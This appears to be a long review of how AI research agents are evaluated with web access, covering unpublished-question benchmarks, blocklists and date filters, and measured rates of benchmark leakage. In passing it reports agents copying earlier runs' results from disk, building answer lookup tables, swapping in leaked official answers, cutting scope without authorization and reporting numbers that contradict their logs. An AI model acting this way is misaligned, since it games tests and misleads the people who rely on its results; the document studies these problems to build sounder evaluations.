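The description of one task, about simulating differential equations on a quantum computer, names two earlier papers and is written for an agent that has read them or will read them. One of the two has a better mathematical method than the original paper but no complete circuit for running it, so the agent has to fit that method into the original paper's circuit design. The agent can find the main ingredients in print but not the combination. The earlier papers are therefore background knowledge, which an agent without web access would have to remember.

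There is no reference answer to grade against, so each scientist set conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Lee and colleagues turned these into two rubrics, or lists of questions for a grader. One covers integrity, such as whether the paper's numbers match the experiment logs. The other covers the required files and the scientific goals. The task description also includes all the conditions, so the agents knew the standard they had to meet.

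Nine agents attempted every problem, and GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 submissions four times. No submission met all the conditions. The integrity check alone ruled out 114, most often because the paper didn't match its code (90 submissions) or reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85). The table shows selected agents.

| Agent's model | Submissions that passed the integrity check | Integrity questions passed | Other questions passed |
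|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 57.4% | 52.9% |

The overall result of zero makes the agents look worse than they were, because a submission fails if it misses a single question. If 90% were enough, GPT-6 Astra would have met the scientific goals on four of the 15 problems. Many failures also had little to do with science. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate.

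The integrity results depend partly on the grader. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the submissions with a different model and software, which passed twice as many. It also had people check 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run, so the agents were careless with real results more often than they invented results.

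Rubric requirements about literature or originality went unmet in 34 of the 45 submissions from open-weight models, but in only 29 of the 90 from the other models. All the agents could use the same web, so access alone didn't ensure good use of earlier work. The stronger models may have searched better or known more to begin with.

Even a paper that passes the literature questions may not have benefited from its sources. In one case, an agent wrote a paper about models of the forces between atoms. The scientist complained that it summarized earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method, but the automatic grader had judged the same discussion substantive. Lee and colleagues conclude that an expert is needed to tell whether a paper builds on earlier work or only cites it.

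They also read the logs of 64 runs to find out why agents failed. Three problems recurred: agents checked their own work poorly, didn't fix known shortcomings, and cut the scope of the project without authorization. None of these problems is about reading, and the analysis does not include how often the agents searched.

### Questions from papers awaiting publication

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. They call the method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper.

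An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. For each, it had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional GPU credit and access to the open web. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other required the agent to design an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data.

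The researchers who wrote the human papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if they had been submitted to the conference. They gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw most of the same weaknesses.

The verdict on the agents' reading was mixed. The reviewers were impressed by the literature review, but Kirgis and colleagues found that the final papers engaged with the literature only shallowly. The agents cited 16 works on personality and 36 on TabPFN, while the human papers cited 52 and 69. A short reference list doesn't prove that a paper is shallow, so the reviewers' specific complaints are more informative:

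- The TabPFN paper proposed its own alarm. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, found two conflicting descriptions of it. Under one, it was exactly an existing method, and under the other, it was part of a different existing method.
- The same agent wrote its own version of D3M, an earlier alarm that it used for comparison, although D3M's code is public. Nguyen asked for a comparison with the original.
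- The other agent chose five personality traits by hand. David Africa, another of the human authors, thought it should have had a principled reason for its choice, such as using an established set of traits from psychology.

At least in the TabPFN case, the agent knew about the relevant work. It had borrowed a statistical test from one of the two existing methods, and the task description mentioned D3M by name. The agent apparently had trouble judging what was new and what it could reuse, which more web access would not fix.

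The agents' early ideas also suggest that they knew the field reasonably well. Both reviewers said these ideas resembled their own first approaches. But the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small or artificial tests, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues had earlier run both tasks with the same model but without its reasoning mode. Those agents only skimmed the literature, and their papers were worse. The reasoning mode could also have improved the experiments and the writing, so the comparison doesn't show that reading more improves a paper.

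An expert had already reviewed some of the literature for the agents. The TabPFN task description lists several families of existing alarms and explains why they may not suit this kind of model.

### TasteVal's private tasks

The eight tasks in TasteVal cover topics such as choosing training data, training small language models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure research decisions separately from programming, so the tested model describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out and reports the results. Each run has 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours overall.

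They compare each model with the best human attempt at the same task:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert reached a score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. When two runs end with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it needed less than half as much compute as the best expert attempt. The interval is wide mainly because results vary greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks.

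Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of the 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the literature before the task began, when the experts knew only roughly what the problem would be. The models had tools for searching the web and opening pages. Reading time didn't count towards the GPU budget, and the median model run lasted 48 of the allowed 120 hours, so most models had plenty of time to read.

Jaffe and Sherburn do not report how many searches the models made, but the appendices and additional experiments contain some indirect evidence. They used Claude Fable 5, with web access, to compare 540 of the models' final submissions with published work. Each submission got one of four labels:

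- Tuned: a known recipe, possibly with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of published components.
- Modified: at least one published component with a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one component that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier of 0.5 or more were composed. The experts worked in much the same way, with 72% of their submissions composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified. Doing well therefore depends heavily on choosing and combining known techniques. The labels can't show whether a model remembered those techniques or looked them up.

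In another test, Opus 5.0 had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It searched the literature much more widely and was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as usual (interval 0.86 to 2.18). The interval includes 1, so the improvement could be due to chance. The model also began predicting results and setting rules for when to stop an experiment, so wider reading is only one possible explanation.

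Models can find useful datasets online as well as papers. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding how the score was calculated. Opus 5.0 often responded by building its own test from public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5, an older model, mostly set aside part of the training data as a test, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly.

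An agent with open web access may also be able to find a task's test data, even when no solution has been published. In an example task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use, the agent selects training text in nine languages. The hidden test text comes from FineWeb-2, a public dataset, so an agent could try to download it. The rules forbid this and require all training text to come from the supplied files. Test data therefore need their own protection, as they did in the finance task where an agent built a lookup table from downloaded answers. In TasteVal, an AI auditor and then a person check for broken rules, and they found none in the final submissions of the four strongest models in the standard setup.

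### Whether the answer is really missing from the web

Nobody can prove that an answer has never been published. *ScholarStack* (2026), which describes a system for organizing papers for research agents, warns that failing to find overlap with earlier work does not show that an idea is new. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) similarly notes that calling a result "new" means only that nobody found it in the literature they could reach.

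Scientists can easily miss follow-ups to their own papers. The eight older papers in *Into the Unknown* had 1,556 citations between them by September 2026, including 428 for one paper on molecular energies. The seven papers from 2026 had only 19 between them, so the risk of missing a follow-up is much smaller. Researchers might also publish the same idea without citing the original paper.

Some of the ideas are public even though the results are not. For example, the original paper on simulating plasma waves with a quantum chip suggests the same kind of extension the agent has to try, so anyone who read the paper could have started work on it.

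A missed paper would probably do less harm here than on a task built from a published result, because the agent would still have to run its own experiments and meet conditions that the earlier paper didn't cover. But the agent could copy much of the paper's design, and a grader might then credit the agent with somebody else's idea.

Researchers can reduce the risk with a separate search for earlier work. In *rTaste* (2026), which tests agents' judgment about early-stage research, a model compares each proposed experiment with the closest earlier papers, using search tools that return nothing posted after a set date. It labels the experiment as equivalent to existing work, a close variant, distinct or unknown, and must name the paper if it chooses "equivalent". The "close variant" label is especially useful because a paper that used a different dataset may already have largely settled the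 question. Outsiders could run this check on the public questions, but only the designers could run it on TasteVal's private tasks.

None of the nine agents in *Into the Unknown* met all of a scientist's goals, which is weak evidence that complete answers were not easy to find. The evidence is weak because an agent could find a good method and still fail to carry it out.

### How unpublished questions expire

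A research question stops being contamination-proof when somebody publishes the answer. The personality paper became public soon after the shadow evaluation ended. Anyone who repeats the test with open web access now has to block that paper, and models with later training cutoffs may have learned its results.

Publishing an evaluation can also leak information. The TabPFN paper was still private when Kirgis and colleagues released their study, so they withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for that question. But they published the question and Nguyen's review, in which Nguyen confirms from experience that the internal signals the agent tried do not work. A later agent that found the review could skip those signals, which would be a real advantage on a six-day task.

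Lee and colleagues released much more, including the tasks, the data, and the agents' logs and papers, so each of the 15 problems has nine public attempts. An agent would learn little from the rubrics, because the task descriptions already contain the conditions. No attempt is a complete answer, but a new agent could start from GPT-6 Astra's submission, add the missing files and score higher than most agents that did all the work themselves. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the rubrics include checks for outside code, but a grader would find it harder to spot a borrowed idea.

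A good reason to release the files anyway is that outsiders can then check the work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues needed every agent's files to discover that most unsupported numbers were misattributed. Keeping tasks private, as Jaffe and Sherburn do, protects them for longer but prevents such checks. Other researchers could also still happen to publish a solution to the same problem.

Evaluators can replace old questions with new ones. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the shadow evaluations, Kapoor and Narayanan say they plan to run more of them regularly. Each new unpublished paper provides a fresh question, but results from different years are hard to compare because a higher score might reflect an easier question. Running an older model alongside the latest one on the new questions would help, as long as the older model's software and budget stayed the same.

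Small samples also make such comparisons harder. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because an expert needs days to review one properly. The other studies have only a few more questions.

| | Lee and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| Main runs per model on each question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Public material | Tasks, data, logs and agents' papers | Questions and reviews; logs and agent's paper for one question | One unused example task |
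| Arm without web access | No | No | No |

### What a closed-book arm would add

None of the three studies tested the same agents without web access, so their results don't show how much reading contributed. The agents may have relied heavily on what they found, or worked mostly from memory and searched to confirm what they already believed, as models often did in LiveBrowseComp.

A closed-book arm would be easier to interpret here than in PACE, where the live web also contained the proofs that agents had to write. If the answer really is unpublished, any improvement from web access must come from background knowledge, data or software.

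TasteVal is the best place to test the effect of reading, because the model that makes the research decisions is separate from the coding agent. Evaluators could remove the decision-making model's search tools but leave the coding agent online, so it could still install packages and download pretrained models. Comparing runs with and without the search tools would then isolate the effect of reading.

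The cost would be modest. A run with Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average. Six runs on each of the seven tasks it accepts would therefore cost about $12,000, compared with an average of $9,123 for one expert attempt.

But the result would probably be imprecise. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared two setups of Opus 4.8 on all eight tasks, the ratio of their multipliers was 1.05, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.67. With the same relative uncertainty, the interval would exclude no effect only if the estimate reached about 1.6. A search tool that made a model 20% more efficient would be valuable, but an experiment of this size could easily miss it. Adding tasks would help more than repeating runs, because differences between tasks cause most of the uncertainty.

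Testing several generations of models with and without web access would also help explain how fast they are improving. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Newer models have usually been trained on more recent papers, which might account for part of the improvement. If so, older models should gain more from web access, since they can look up the newer papers.

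Evaluators would need a different main score for *Into the Unknown*. No agent met all the conditions with web access, so the strict score could not fall if access were removed. The share of rubric questions passed would be more useful. It should exclude questions about citing literature, because an agent that can't check its references might fail those even if its science were just as good.

The scores in the shadow evaluations are also too low to drop much. Comparing the first ideas of agents with and without web access might reveal more. If an agent without access also started with ideas like the human authors', those ideas probably did not depend on searching. If it reinvented existing methods more often than an agent with access, that would be evidence that reading helps agents recognize what is already known.

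Reading might also make agents less original, as Prime Intellect suspected after a few runs. Questions with no published answer would be a good way to test this, since agents couldn't score well by copying the answer, whether or not they had web access.

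## Search with the answer filtered out, and how often it leaks

Unpublished research questions are scarce and can expire, so many benchmark designers start from a published paper and try to filter it out while letting the agent read everything else. The filter has to catch the answer wherever it appears on the web. Audits of search agents suggest this is hard, but they mostly cover quiz questions, and leak rates on research tasks are largely unknown.

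### How ResearchGym hides a paper

Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers that had received special recognition at major 2025 conferences. They used a language model and some simple rules to cut the list to 90 papers with public code, objective scores and modest computing needs. People then chose the final five, which contain 39 sub-tasks.

The researchers had to remove each paper's method from the starter code and keep the paper out of web search results. The code was harder to clean because traces of a method can remain in utility functions, settings files and option names. Two of the researchers reconciled their edits line by line. They also put each method back and confirmed that it roughly reproduced the paper's scores, which shows that the task works but not that every clue is gone.

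Sometimes a clue could not be removed from the repository. In the continual-learning task, a model learns new classes of image in stages and must not forget the old ones. The hidden method is a variant of LoRA, a technique that adapts a large network by training small add-on matrices. Baselines in the repository also use LoRA, so deleting the LoRA code would have broken them, but keeping it points the agent towards the answer.

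The agents had a general web search tool and access keys for Semantic Scholar (a database of papers), Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and datasets) and Kaggle. The search tool returned only pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses.

| Kind of page | Blocked addresses |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 57 |
| Mirrors and archives | 31 |
| Official proceedings | 21 |
| Author and project pages | 19 |
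| GitHub | 16 |
| Academic aggregators | 16 |

Hiding a single paper required blocking between 29 and 34 addresses, so a designer who blocked only the obvious ones would have left many copies accessible.

The date limit and the blocklist each exclude some copies that the other misses. A date limit excludes recent copies that aren't on the blocklist. But some search tools, including the one in Claude Code, have no date limit, so agents that use them depend on the blocklist alone.

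Garikaparthi and colleagues give the date limit as October 2024 in their main text but as December 31, 2024 in their description of the search tool. Two of the five papers first appeared online on October 21 and 23, 2024, so with the later date, only the blocklist would have hidden them. Garikaparthi and colleagues also describe the date limit as a filter on web search and mention no similar limit for Semantic Scholar, where agents could follow citations and download papers.

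### Agents that rarely searched

The main agent ran on GPT-5, with 12 hours and $10 for model calls per run. It attempted each task three times and beat the best baseline in 1 of the 15 runs. On average, it completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but this did not improve the results.

In ResearchGym, the agent was told to survey the literature with the search tool before settling on an idea, but it rarely did. The test was therefore close to closed-book in practice, even though the rules allowed search. The filters also got little testing, so even finding no leaks at all would be weak evidence that they work.

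The one successful run included no web searches. The task was to identify which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction. On the main measure, the agent scored 0.589, against 0.448 for the best baseline and 0.463 for the hidden paper. On a second measure, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573.

The agent proposed explaining the gap between the model's two most likely predictions instead of the top prediction alone. Two papers from late 2025 proposed something similar, and Garikaparthi and colleagues call this convergent discovery. They also cite a 2022 paper that explained predictions by contrasting them with the alternatives, so GPT-5 may have been adapting an idea from its training data.

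In the more than 20 continual-learning runs examined, every method combined LoRA with a penalty for changing weights that had mattered for earlier classes. The methods had different names but were otherwise nearly interchangeable. More reading might have given the agents other ideas.

However, the task description advised agents to use LoRA or something inspired by it, so the LoRA half of the template is not evidence that they lacked imagination. The shared penalty is better evidence. So is the image-caption matching task, whose description suggested no technique, yet every method centred on making the model more confident in its own predictions. Garikaparthi and colleagues think agents often took their first idea from the baselines in the starter code and stayed with it.

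### Telling agents the hidden idea

In another experiment, the agent ran each task once with a hint that briefly described the hidden method's main idea, without code or settings. An agent could learn about as much from a sentence or two in a later paper that cites the method, so the experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a partial leak would help.

The table shows the agent's score as a share of the hidden paper's score.

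| Task | Average of three runs without hint | Best of three | One run with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Tokenizing materials science text | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Matching images with captions | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Average (no valid result = 0) | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

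No run with a hint beat the best baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limited the agent more than a shortage of ideas did.

According to the logs, GPT-5's plan for the reinforcement-learning task correctly described the hidden method, which uses artificial experience for part of its training. But its program never produced any artificial experience, so the run did not test the idea. On the time-series task, the agent implemented the hidden method closely, but its results were below the baseline, and the grading script rejected them because the files were in the wrong folders.

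The hint may not have been useless. Each task had only one run with the hint, and it is fairer to compare that run with the average of the ordinary runs than with the best of them. By that standard, the hint run did better on three tasks and worse on two. But ordinary runs varied widely, ending anywhere from 4% to 93% of the baseline's score on continual learning, so one run per task can't show whether the hint helped.

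The largest apparent gain was on materials text, where the main score combines two tests. The gain came from completing both tests, which the hint run did and no ordinary run did. The hint run scored 75.7 on the first test and 67.5 on the second, lower than the 82.31 and 83.25 that separate ordinary runs had reached.

The tasks also left little room for a good idea to raise the score. On four of the five, the hidden method beats the best baseline by about 5% or less. On continual learning, for example, the baseline reaches 86.75% accuracy and the hidden method 88.01%, so knowing the answer could add about one point. A broken program could lower accuracy by 80 points.

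Current agents would probably get more of these programs to work than GPT-5 did, so filters matter more as agents get better at execution, even if the leak rate stays the same.

### Blocklists and date limits in other benchmarks

PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, needs to filter out less because the agent is given a published paper, including its method, and has to reproduce the results from scratch. Each paper has a blocklist covering the original code and known reproductions of it, and the agent may read the rest of the web.

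AstaBench (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, instead provides a standard tool for searching scientific papers that can leave out everything after a chosen date. PACE uses a stricter version of this approach, providing frozen abstracts without the full text.

A blocklist suits PaperBench because code usually has few copies, which designers can list. It is riskier when the hidden answer is an idea, because other papers may explain it. A date limit hides those explanations, but it also hides all the harmless work from the same period.

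Blocking a benchmark may also leave the material it was built from accessible. *AGENT2WORLD* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that writes simulators, programs that calculate how an environment changes after each action. One agent searches the web for details that the task description leaves out. The blocked pages included the Hugging Face pages of two benchmarks, the source code of a third, and the code of OpenAI Gym, a library of standard environments.

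On the third benchmark, which has 18 environments, adding the web research agent raised the system's planning score from 0.29 to 0.48. This score measures how useful a simulator is for planning, where 0 is no better than acting at random and 1 is as good as planning with the real environment. The system's accuracy in predicting the next step barely changed, at 0.54 with the agent and 0.52 without it.

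Some of this gain may be leakage. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the instructions name a standard environment and tell the agent to identify the exact version and search the official documentation, which can describe the rules that the simulator has to reproduce. But a programmer doing the same job would read that documentation first, so blocking it would make the task less realistic.

### How often search agents find the benchmark

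In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that builds datasets and evaluations, measured how often agents find the test itself online. They gave questions from three public benchmarks to three agents from the search company Perplexity, then checked every page the agents retrieved for copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face.

The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, and about 1% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. In one case, an agent had worked out a wrong answer, found the official one in a copy someone else had uploaded, and used that instead.

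Agents were more accurate on the leaked HLE questions than on the others, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the leaked questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even a drop of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions would change the overall score by only about half a point, though that can still matter when the leading models' scores are close.

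Hugging Face may not have been the only source of leaks. In another test, the agents could read only pages from before each benchmark's release. Their HLE and SimpleQA scores were lower than with unrestricted search, but still well above their scores without search. Later pages had apparently helped, but it's unclear from this test whether they contained benchmark questions or just useful new information.

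### Three levels of leakage

A page on Hugging Face may contain the benchmark's name without its answers, and an answer may appear on some other site. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* therefore separates three levels:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: a search returns addresses that point to the benchmark or to sites that commonly host such questions.
- Question-context leakage: a page contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer.
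- Explicit answer leakage: a page contains both the question and its answer.

The researchers detect the first level by comparing addresses with a list of patterns. For the second, they find the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share and divide its length by the length of the question. For the third, a language model judges whether the page gives direct evidence for the answer. On one benchmark, this judge caught 83.3% of the answer leaks people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real.

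They ran an open-source agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. The table shows the share of questions with each kind of leak, calculated from their counts. A question can have more than one kind of leak.

| Benchmark | Questions | Metadata | Question context | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% |
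| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| HLE, medical subset | 149 | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.04% | 0.9% |

The metadata figures overstate the problem because the patterns include general sites such as GitHub. The answer leaks are more serious, and older exam questions leaked most, probably because exam-preparation sites and forums have copied them for years.

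Finding the official answer clearly improved accuracy. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 7.7% of cases just before it found the official one and in 89.7% at the next step. The first figure is artificially low because a step with no stated answer counts as wrong. Finding only the question's wording did not consistently help. On four of the benchmarks, though, an answer leak was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely at any given step after the agent had found the wording, so finding it could serve as an early warning.

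*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, a figure that comes from HLE. It appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions without metadata leakage, 20.8%. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most two of the four points. With only 149 questions, the rest could easily be due to chance.

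Leakage probably mattered more on MedMCQA, where search raised the agent's score from 72.5% to 87.3%. The agent got about 95% of the questions with leaked answers right. If it would otherwise have got 72.5% of them right, the leaks added 0.243 × (95 − 72.5), or about 5.5 points, more than a third of the improvement from search.

A high leak rate may barely raise an agent's score if the agent can already answer most of the questions without search. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

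Restricting the sources doesn't always prevent leaks either. Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. But its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Research tasks built from published papers have the same weakness, because the answer comes from the literature the agent should read.

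### Why long tasks leak more

Leakage rates per question can understate leakage on a research task, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to find the answer. On MedQA, Tongyi Deep Research took six to seven steps per question and found an explicit answer in 39 of its 8,344 steps (0.47%). At the same rate, the chance of at least one leak in 100 steps would be 1 − (1 − 39/8,344)¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

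This is only an illustration, because steps in a real run are not independent, a blocklist would lower the rate, and a research agent does many things besides searching. But an agent that works for 12 hours and searches as often as designers hope could open hundreds of pages, so a filter that looks adequate on short questions may fail on a long project.

### What text matching can detect

The easiest way to look for leaks is to search the retrieved pages for sequences of words from the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) does this for 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The researchers searched for the beginning of each question and took the first five results. They flagged a question if the results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and also the exact text of the correct answer.

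This flagged 13.8% of the questions. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3%, but a match without enough of the question's wording could be a coincidence, especially when the answer is short. Requiring both the answer and the wording removes many of these false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that this also misses paraphrased questions, so the true rate may be higher.

(They also estimate that leakage adds about 5.4 points to accuracy in science and engineering. This estimate comes from multiplying accuracy by the leak rate and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so it is not a measured effect.)

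Small edits can defeat a check for matching word sequences. An 80-word passage contains 73 overlapping eight-word sequences. Changing every eighth word alters all 73 but leaves 70 of the 80 words the same. Checking for ten-word sequences gives fewer accidental matches but is even easier to defeat.

Research ideas are harder to detect than quiz questions because people normally restate them. The hidden continual-learning method separates each update into a direction and a size, freezes the old directions and keeps training the sizes. Another paper could say that "earlier update vectors stay fixed while the network relearns how strongly to apply them". The two descriptions share no long sequence of words, but either would give an agent the idea.

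Text matching is good at finding copied questions, code and abstracts, and a match is strong evidence of a copy. But the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the agent didn't find the idea. A language model can compare meanings, but it has to judge how much similarity is too much, and it also makes mistakes.

### How filters fail

Filters on research tasks have at least five weaknesses:

- Mirrors: anybody can upload another copy after the designers have finished their blocklist. Restricting access to the original doesn't prevent this, since a person with access can repost it.
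- Later papers that describe the method: by October 2025, three of the ResearchGym papers had 49 citations between them. None of the blocklist's six categories is for papers that cite the hidden one, so an agent without a date limit could read them.
- Wrong dates: Perplexity's date filter uses information stored with each page, and pages without it may get through. A page can also keep its original date after somebody adds new material.
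- Paraphrase: a filter that looks for the paper's title or wording will miss a blog post that explains the same idea in other words.
- Recall: no search filter can remove what a model learned in training, and models in *LiveBrowseComp* answered many supposedly hard-to-find questions without searching at all.

Recall is also difficult to detect from scores. Evaluators sometimes look for a drop in accuracy on material published after a model's training cutoff, but Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that this pattern depends heavily on how the questions are written. Questions generated by a language model can produce a very different pattern from fill-in-the-blank questions on the same material. A steady score across the cutoff is therefore poor evidence that recall played no part.

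Web filters also don't block access to files on the agent's own machine. In an early ResearchGym run, Claude Code searched the disk, found results from earlier runs and copied them into its own project. Garikaparthi and colleagues fixed this before the final runs by isolating each workspace.

They also used GPT-5 to audit the logs for cheating. Its instructions covered altered grading scripts, invented results and misuse of test data, but not whether the agent had found the hidden paper. A leakage audit would need to examine every page the agent opened. It could start from the three levels in the medical study, treating the paper's method or code as the explicit answer. Later papers on the same problem would be the hardest to classify, because they may contain only background or may reveal the idea in one sentence.

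### When a filter removes too much

Designers could prevent more leaks by blocking more pages, but they would also block literature that the human researchers could read. Two of the ResearchGym papers appeared in June 2025, so an October 2024 cutoff hides at least seven months of literature that was public before they came out. A separate cutoff for each task, set just before its paper first appeared, would restore most of it.

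Blocking a whole site can do even more damage. Han and colleagues could block all of Hugging Face because their agents only had to answer questions. In a machine learning task, the same block would cut agents off from pretrained models and datasets, so ResearchGym gives them a key to the site. Similarly, ResearchGym blocks 16 individual GitHub addresses rather than all of GitHub, because agents may need other people's code.

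Filtering by topic would be even worse. A rule that blocked every page mentioning LoRA would probably hide the continual-learning paper and most descriptions of it, but it would also hide the original LoRA paper, several of the baselines and much ordinary work on adapting neural networks. An agent might then fail because it could not read what researchers in the field already know.

Before running any agent, evaluators could test whether the filter leaks the answer or blocks too much. To check for leaks, they could run filtered searches for the hidden paper's title, the name of its method and several paraphrases of its main idea. To check whether the filter blocks too much, they could look up every work in the paper's bibliography, which is a sample of legitimate background reading. If the filter blocks 15 of 50 references, the agent is missing a large part of what the human researchers used.

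## Tasks that supply their own reading material

A designer can choose everything the agent reads and supply it as a fixed set of texts, instead of providing a search tool and trying to keep one paper out of the results. If the task depends on something in those texts that the model can't have learned in training, the agent has to read them to score well. The designer can also run the task without the texts to see how far the score falls.

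The hard part is finding texts new to the model. Designers have used recent papers, a book about a language that is almost absent from the web, and documents they altered or invented.

### Turning a paper into code

*ResearchCodeBench* (Hua, Hua et al., 2025) tested whether models could implement new ideas from leading machine learning papers of 2024 and 2025. The best of more than 30 models implemented less than 40% of the code correctly.

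That figure describes the models of 2025, and rerunning the benchmark now would not reliably update it. Current models have later training cutoffs, so the papers are no longer new to them. A higher score could come from better reading, better programming or recall of the published code.

*SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) is a similar benchmark with 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing. For each task, the model gets the passage that describes an algorithm, some related literature, the surrounding code and the signature of the function it has to write. Ten test cases check the result. The benchmark uses papers from 2024 to reduce leakage, but that protection has since expired in the same way. It would be useful to run each task again without the algorithm's description, because anything the model still got right would have to come from recall, the other material or general programming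 skill.

A model can understand a paper and still score low on such tasks. In *PRBench* (2026), agents had to reproduce the results of physics papers. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. It was good at understanding the methods, but all the agents were much worse at writing correct code and matching the published numbers. None reproduced a paper from start to finish. A test of reading therefore needs either a separate score for understanding or a task easy enough to program that the score depends mainly on reading.

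### Choosing what to test after reading a paper

In *rTaste*, the agent decides what to do with a paper. The study used seven language-processing papers that first appeared in August and September 2026, and tested six models on them in early October. Each agent got the full text, images of the pages and the code, but no summary or suggested direction. It proposed five small experiments, estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them. Separate agents then ran every experiment.

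The models that judged the 415 proposals rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. About two-thirds of the experiments that ran built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction.

The agents could also search arXiv, and two comparisons give some idea of how much this helped. In one, each of the six models listed ten follow-up experiments after seeing only the paper. These lists included 44% of the agents' proposals, so a model could come up with those without reading anything else.

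The study also compared the agents' forecasts with those of fresh copies of the same model, which read the paper and the five proposals but had neither the code nor a search tool. It scored both sets with the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, and always forecasting the usual pass rate would have scored 0.240. The agents' advantage over the fresh copies was only 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.021).

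This is weaker evidence against reading than it looks. Each proposal had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, so the fresh copy benefited from whatever the proposal's author had learned. Both also had the paper, and without an arm that lacked it, the study can't show how much the paper itself helped. Every judgment of quality came from a model, with no human baseline.

### Learning a language from one book

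The best-known early test of this kind is Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), introduced in 2023. The model has to translate between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no web presence. The materials are a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences, according to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a way of compressing long texts.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested whether models score well because they study the grammar and apply it, by separating the book's explanations from its example sentences. The benefit came from the examples, and there was no evidence that the explanations helped with translation. Models could use grammatical information for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

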